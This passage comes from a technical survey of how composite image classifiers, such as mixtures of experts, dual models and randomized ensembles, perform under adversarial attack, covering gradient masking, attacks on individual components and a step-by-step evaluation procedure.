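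A pair can tolerate more errors than a system that divides the classes by hard routing. With hard routing, the coarse network and the right fine network must both be correct, on clean and attacked images alike. In a pair, the robust network can be correct under attack on its own, and on clean images either network can compensate for the other's mistakes. Both are also trained on every class, whereas each CIFAR-100 fine network was trained on only one-twentieth of the images.

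The choice between members is also harder to manipulate. MixedNUTS and the entropy rule rely on the confidence of a network trained to be robust, and ACES can prove that some of these choices will not change. The mixing network in adaptive smoothing is a separate target for attack, which may be why adaptive smoothing lost more robustness than MixedNUTS on CIFAR-100 with the same two classifiers. In the HAR network, a fine network that is confident about images unlike any it trained on can overturn a correct choice of group, whereas a pair limits its weak member's influence to $1-\alpha$.

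The best pairs also succeed partly because their component networks are strong. They start from some of the most robust networks available, each with more than 50 times as many parameters as one of Ma and colleagues' ResNet10s. With the older TRADES network as its robust member, adaptive smoothing lost more than ten points under AutoAttack. Robust networks that are seldom confident when wrong would help further, since an accurate network cannot correct its robust partner's confident mistakes on clean images.

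## Tests with stronger attacks and attacks on single components

Composites often look more robust than they are. Purpose-built attacks defeated the early class-splitting ensembles, AdvMoE lost most of its lead over a flat network under AutoAttack, and a short attack on the HAR design's coarse network was more effective than a longer attack on the whole undefended composite. Zhang and colleagues found a far larger overestimate in a mixture with no defence, whose robust accuracy fell from 52.54% to 3.11% when they aimed the attack at its experts.

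### How a composite can mislead an attack

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, and hard routing removes part of that gradient. With top-1 routing, one expert produces the output, and a tiny change to the image almost never changes which expert the router picks, so the gradient describes only the current expert. That expert may withstand every perturbation in the budget even though a small shift would make the router switch to a fragile expert, and the gradient does not steer PGD towards that switch.

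Some mixtures multiply the chosen expert's scores by its router weight, which gives the router a gradient. But this gradient only reflects how the scores would grow or shrink, not what a different expert would output. Under AutoAttack's scale-free loss, the multiplication gives the router no gradient.

Multiplying probabilities, as the HAR network does, causes a different problem. If a network gives the right answer probability $p$, the gradient of its cross-entropy loss with respect to its raw score for that answer has size $1-p$. Suppose the coarse network gives the right group probability 0.9999 and the fine network gives the right class probability 0.6. The fine network's gradient is then 0.4 in size, 4,000 times the coarse network's 0.0001. PGD uses only the sign of the combined gradient at each pixel value, so it attacks the fine network almost exclusively, even if the coarse network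 is easier to fool.

### Signs of gradient masking

Misleading gradients can hide adversarial examples from an attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a common form of this masking.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three causes of obfuscated gradients. Gradients "shatter" when a step in the network is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. They become random when the defence makes random choices. They vanish or explode when the defence repeatedly feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next. Top-1 routing is an example of the first cause, and a composite that picks its network at random is an example of the second.

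Five symptoms commonly accompany masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- Attacks that don't use the gradients succeed more often than attacks that do.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random perturbations fool the network where gradient-based attacks fail.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The test of *Divided We Fall* showed the first symptom of gradient masking. A defense can also combine masking with real robustness. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats high accuracy under gradient-based attacks but only fair accuracy under gradient-free attacks as a possible sign of this mixture.

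The absence of these symptoms is only weak evidence that a defense does not mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have come to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case of masking.

### Attacking the parts of a mixture

Zhang and colleagues tested mixtures of four ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a router that consists of a single layer. They searched for perturbations $\delta$ in three ways, each time trying to make a different quantity give the wrong answer:

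| Target | Quantity attacked |
|---|---|
| Whole mixture | $\sum_i a_i(x+\delta)\,f_i(x+\delta)$ |
| Experts | $\sum_i a_i(x)\,f_i(x+\delta)$ |
| Router | $\sum_i a_i(x+\delta)\,f_i(x)$ |

Here $a_i$ is the router's weight for expert $i$ and $f_i$ is that expert's output. During the search for a perturbation, the attack on the experts computes the router's weights from the clean image, and the attack on the router computes the experts' outputs from the clean image. Zhang and colleagues then gave the perturbed image to both the router and the experts and checked the mixture's answer, so all three figures are accuracies of the complete classifier.

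| Training | Attack method | Clean | Whole attacked | Experts attacked | Router attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | PGD | 92.14% | 52.54% | 3.11% | 54.67% |
| Ordinary | AutoAttack | 92.14% | 14.25% | 2.95% | 55.20% |
| Adversarial | PGD | 79.08% | 53.74% | 73.85% | 78.91% |
| AdvMoE | PGD | 76.83% | 58.67% | 73.79% | 74.03% |
| AdvMoE | AutoAttack | 76.83% | 44.17% | 54.62% | 55.06% |
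| RT-ER | PGD | 77.81% | 69.09% | 75.71% | 72.28% |
| RT-ER | AutoAttack | 75.92% | 54.36% | 57.86% | 54.84% |

The attack on the experts shows that ordinary training gives the mixture almost no robustness, although under PGD on the whole mixture it scores 52.54%, close to the 53.74% for adversarial training. An ideal attack on the whole mixture would do at least as well as the attack on the experts, because it could use any perturbation in the budget, including those that the attack on the experts found. Freezing the router's weights during the search was enough to find them.

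AutoAttack on the whole network did much better than PGD but still missed vulnerable images worth 11 percentage points of accuracy. Smoothing the router helped the attack less. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations against a weighted average of all four experts and tested them on the real top-1 mixture. Accuracy fell from 52.54% to 46.02% with ordinary training, from 53.74% to 51.03% with adversarial training, and from 69.09% to 68.96% with RT-ER. Either the abrupt choice of expert was not the only obstacle to the attack, or the smoothed mixture was a poor approximation of the real one.

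Attacking the experts isn't always more effective than attacking the whole mixture. On TinyImageNet, with vision transformers as experts and a budget of 2/255, AutoAttack reduced an undefended mixture's accuracy to 14.24% when aimed at the whole mixture and to 26.11% when aimed at the experts. The strength of an attack on the experts also depends on the method. When aimed at AdvMoE's experts, PGD left 73.79% accuracy and AutoAttack left 54.62%.

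Zhang and colleagues conclude that the experts are much more vulnerable than the router. This is probably right for the undefended mixture, but their figures don't cleanly separate router errors from expert errors. A perturbation designed to mislead the router also reaches the experts, so it may cause some errors unrelated to routing. Counting how often the chosen expert changed, as Chen and colleagues did, would help separate the effects.

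### Training the second-choice expert

RT-ER, short for "robust training with experts' robustification", is the method that Zhang and colleagues developed in response. If an attacker makes a top-1 router change its choice, the image will probably go to the expert that the router ranked second. RT-ER therefore adds a penalty for that expert to the usual adversarial loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(F(x+\delta),y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_2(x+\delta),\,f_2(x)\big).$$

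Here $f_2$ is the expert with the second-largest router weight on the attacked image, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty works like the one in TRADES, but it applies to an expert that the mixture is not currently using. The main text says that one extra expert is trained per image, but in their appendix Zhang and colleagues give a version that sums the penalty over all the experts, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

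A higher weight $\beta$ trades clean accuracy for robustness. Raising it from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 81.68% to 77.81% and raised accuracy under PGD from 64.13% to 69.09%. At $\beta = 9$, training collapsed and the mixture scored 10%, the same as random guessing. An expert that gives the same output for every image incurs no penalty, so a heavy penalty can push training toward constant outputs.

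AutoAttack reduces RT-ER's robust accuracy by 14.7 points, from 69.09% to 54.36%. The higher figure makes RT-ER seem more than 15 points better than adversarial training. The flat networks of Mądry and colleagues and of TRADES lost only about three points between their published figures and AutoAttack. AdvMoE fell by 14.5 points in the same experiments, so RT-ER still leads it. The two RT-ER rows also have different clean accuracies, which an attack cannot affect, so they may describe different training runs.

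Zhang and colleagues did not test a flat network. Compared with RobustBench's ResNet-18 trained without extra images, RT-ER, which stores four ResNet-18s, is 1.9 points more accurate under AutoAttack but 9.8 points less accurate on clean images. Its AutoAttack figure may also be too high, because Zhang and colleagues describe a 50-step version with a step size of 2/255, whereas the gradient attacks in the standard version adjust their step sizes automatically.

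### Why the lowest figure is the one to report

Since each attack gives an upper bound on the same robust accuracy, the lowest figure is the tightest bound. If $A_j$ is the set of images that attack $j$ defeats, out of $n$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; 1-\frac{|A_1\cup\dots\cup A_m|}{n} \;\le\; \min_j\Big(1-\frac{|A_j|}{n}\Big).$$

In the middle term, an image counts as lost if any attack succeeds on it. As with several kinds of perturbation, this term can be much lower than the minimum on the right if different attacks succeed on different images.

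Zhang and colleagues use the minimum for their single mixtures, but they do not combine the attacks image by image. For their dual model, they mostly compare figures from attacks on the whole model, which changes the result considerably.

### The dual model under attack

The dual model gives the robust RT-ER mixture weight $\alpha$ and an undefended mixture weight $1-\alpha$. Zhang and colleagues first combined two pretrained mixtures without further training. They then trained them jointly, alternating between two updates. One applies the RT-ER loss to the robust half, and the other adjusts both halves to lower the dual model's loss on clean images. These are the results at $\alpha = 0.7$, with the earlier budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for TinyImageNet:

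| Dual model | Clean | Attack method | Whole attacked | Robust half attacked | Standard half attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 89.81% | PGD | 67.81% | 79.47% | 52.93% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 89.81% | AutoAttack | 33.64% | 34.20% | 14.34% |
| CIFAR-10, joint | 92.29% | PGD | 74.62% | 85.42% | 68.73% |
| CIFAR-10, joint | 92.29% | AutoAttack | 54.55% | 51.13% | 45.55% |
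| TinyImageNet, pretrained | 80.74% | AutoAttack | 51.27% | 56.25% | 26.88% |
| TinyImageNet, joint | 84.91% | PGD | 57.39% | 69.58% | 53.32% |
| TinyImageNet, joint | 84.91% | AutoAttack | 52.91% | 60.98% | 28.82% |

In every row, the lowest figure comes from attacking the standard half and feeding the resulting adversarial examples to the whole dual model. For the pretrained CIFAR-10 model, this lowers the bound to 14.34%, from 67.81% with PGD against the whole model.

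Even that may be an overestimate. The standard mixture alone scored 14.25% under AutoAttack, so the robust half seems to have added almost nothing. The same holds under PGD, where the dual model scored 52.93% and the standard mixture alone scored 52.54%. Attacking the standard mixture's experts reduced its accuracy to 2.95%, so attacking those experts within the dual model might bring it close to that level too. Zhang and colleagues did not report this attack.

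The lemma of Bai, Anderson and colleagues may explain why the robust half helped so little. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the combination classifies an image correctly even if the other half is completely fooled, provided the robust half gives the correct class a lead of at least 0.43. The attack succeeded on 85.66% of images, so if both halves output probabilities, as the lemma requires, the robust half fell short of that lead on every one of those images. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that the robust half was not confident enough.

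On CIFAR-10, joint training raised the lowest accuracy under attack by 31 points. Under the attack on the whole network, the jointly trained model appears as robust as RT-ER alone (54.55% compared with 54.36%), and it is 16 points more accurate on clean images. But the attack on the standard half lowers the upper bound on its robustness to 45.55%, so the extra clean accuracy came with a loss of at least some of that apparent robustness. The three attacks defeated 45.45%, 48.87% and 54.45% of images, so the share that survives all three could be anywhere from zero to 45.55%.

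On TinyImageNet, joint training raised the lowest accuracy under attack by only two points. PGD and AutoAttack on the whole jointly trained model gave accuracies within five points of each other, which would normally be reassuring, but attacking the standard half alone lowered accuracy by another 24 points.

The PGD results at other weights can also overstate robustness. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the pretrained CIFAR-10 model scored 70.73% when PGD attacked the whole model, slightly more than the robust mixture scored alone, so adding an undefended network appeared to increase robustness. Attacking only the standard half lowered the score to 60.87%.

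### Choosing a network at random

A composite can also pick one of its networks at random for each image. It then runs only that network, and an attacker can't influence the choice as they could with a router. If the composite picks network $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, its accuracy on an attacked image is the sum of $\alpha_i$ over the networks that still classify the image correctly.

Pinot and colleagues proposed such a defence in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020). They adversarially trained one network, then trained another on images that fooled the first. The pair appeared about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network. Their test used a version of PGD that raises the average loss of the two networks.

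Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag explained in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* why this attack can fail. For example, suppose an image is described by two numbers $(a, b)$, both initially zero. One network errs when $a$ exceeds 1 and the other when $b$ exceeds 1, and the attacker may move the image a Euclidean distance of 1.2. Moving it to (1.2, 0) fools one network, which halves the composite's accuracy. But the attack follows the average gradient, which points diagonally, and so moves the image to about (0.85, 0.85), where both networks are still right.

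Restarting from other points doesn't help here. If the networks' scores for the true class are $1-a$ and $1-b$, the average logistic loss is about 0.62 at the diagonal point and 0.56 at (1.2, 0). The attack finds the point of maximum loss, but that point doesn't cause a misclassification. In the experiments too, adding ten random restarts slightly raised measured accuracy, from 61.10% to 62.95%.

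Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the networks one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be sampled. It estimates where each network's nearest decision boundary lies, moves the image towards it, and keeps the move unless the composite's accuracy rises. Against a pair of ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ARC reduced accuracy from 61.10% to 40.71%. Across five architectures, accuracy was 14 to 20 points lower under ARC than under PGD on the average loss.

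Under ARC, every pair's accuracy was lower than the corresponding single network's accuracy under PGD, which was 45.66% for the ResNet-20. That comparison exaggerates the pairs' disadvantage, because ARC also lowers the single ResNet-20's accuracy, to 42.36%.

Attacking the two networks separately with ordinary PGD would already have exposed the error. The composite used the robust network about 90% of the time, and PGD fooled that network on 54.34% of images, which leaves at most 10% accuracy on each of them. On the other 45.66%, an attacker could always fool the second network, which had no robustness to attacks aimed at it, and leave at most 90%. The composite's accuracy therefore can't exceed

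$$0.5434 \times 0.10 + 0.4566 \times 0.90 \approx 46.5\%.$$

### When random choice does help

The defence failed because of how its networks were made. Choosing between classifiers at random can still help. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives a small example in which an attacker can fool either of two classifiers on every input, but choosing between them at random lowers the error from 100% to 75%, because on half of the inputs no single perturbation fools both.

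Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned this idea into an exact condition. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be two networks' error rates under the best possible attack, and let $P$ be the share of images on which an attacker can fool either network but never both with one perturbation. Random choice beats the better network if and only if $P > |\eta_1-\eta_2|$. Equal probabilities are then best, and the error is

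$$\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-P).$$

If the two networks have error rates of 55% and 57% and $P = 10\%$, choosing between them at random gives an error rate of 51%. If one network has no robustness, as in the defence of Pinot and colleagues, random choice beats the other network alone only when $P$ exceeds that network's robust accuracy.

Random choice is also never less robust than its worst member, whereas averaging can be. Dbouk and Shanbhag give an example with two linear classifiers, where a positive score for the true class means a correct answer. The first scores 1 on one input and −3 on another, and the second scores −3 and 1. Each classifier gets one input right, but their scores sum to −2 on both inputs, so the average gets both wrong.

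New experiments under ARC found modest gains at a budget of 8/255:

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-20 | 73.18% | 41.99% |
| Five, independently trained, random choice | 73.90% | 45.77% |
| Five, trained with BARRE, random choice | 76.28% | 47.35% |
| One ResNet-18 | 80.96% | 48.72% |
| Four, independently trained, random choice | 80.99% | 51.43% |
| Four, trained with BARRE, random choice | 83.54% | 52.13% |

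BARRE adds one network at a time and trains it on images that attack the current composite. Independently trained networks already gave most of the robustness gain. The composites need no more computation per image than one network, though a device must store all the networks. PGD on the average loss was also less misleading here. The five independently trained ResNet-20s kept 49.31% accuracy under it, 3.5 points above ARC's figure, while the gap for the earlier pair was 20 points.

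*Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) shows that ARC, too, can miss a perturbation that fools several networks at once. If the budget in the two-number example rises to 1.45, the diagonal attack reaches about (1.03, 1.03) and fools both networks. ARC moves first to (1.45, 0), then to about (0.58, 1.33), and never fools more than one network at a time.

So neither attack is better in every case. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues designed their attack to move from perturbations that fool some networks to ones that fool more, and report that it is better at fooling several networks together. They also note that RobustBench excludes defences that make random choices when classifying, because these often only make gradient-based attacks harder.

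### A test procedure for composites

These failures suggest an order for testing a composite. The same images and budget should apply throughout, so that the results can be combined.

1. **Attack the whole composite.** Use PGD with many steps and several starting points, and run the same attack on an undefended copy. If the undefended copy keeps more than a few per cent of its accuracy at 8/255, the attack is not working. This check alone would have cast doubt on the 52.54% that Zhang and colleagues measured.

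2. **Smooth the router.** Replace the hard choice with a weighted average while searching for perturbations, but test them on the real composite. Repeat the search with the router's weights frozen at their values for the clean image.

3. **Attack each part.** Aim separately at the router or coarse network, at individual experts, and at each half of a pair, and give every perturbed image to the whole composite. The search should return its best perturbation even when the targeted part survives, because a drop in that part's confidence may be enough to change the final answer. The original AutoAttack code does not do this. Bai and colleagues modified its two versions of PGD to return the perturbation that left the smallest margin.

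4. **Count an image as lost if any attack succeeds.** The surviving share is the bound to report, alongside clean accuracy. For a composite that chooses at random, record instead the lowest expected accuracy that any perturbation achieves on each image, and use both ARC and PGD on the average loss.

5. **Run AutoAttack on the whole and add its successes to the count.** Its cross-entropy component is not enough by itself. Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, found that it overestimated the robustness of several flat networks by about three to six points in the maximum norm, compared with AutoAttack's targeted component. They propose a cheaper attack that starts with the cross-entropy loss and then switches to the scale-free one. It came within 0.2 points of the targeted component on 11 of 12 networks, usually in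 a fifth to an eighth of the time, which would make repeated attacks on many experts more affordable.

6. **Compare the composite with flat networks of equal size and equal computation.** Hard routing usually makes these two different networks. For a top-1 mixture of four ResNet-18s, a single ResNet-18 needs about the same computation per image, while a network with four times as many parameters matches its size. Both need the same training images, equally careful tuning and an attack of the same strength. If the composite's experts each cover every class, a plain average of the same number of independently trained networks is a third useful baseline.
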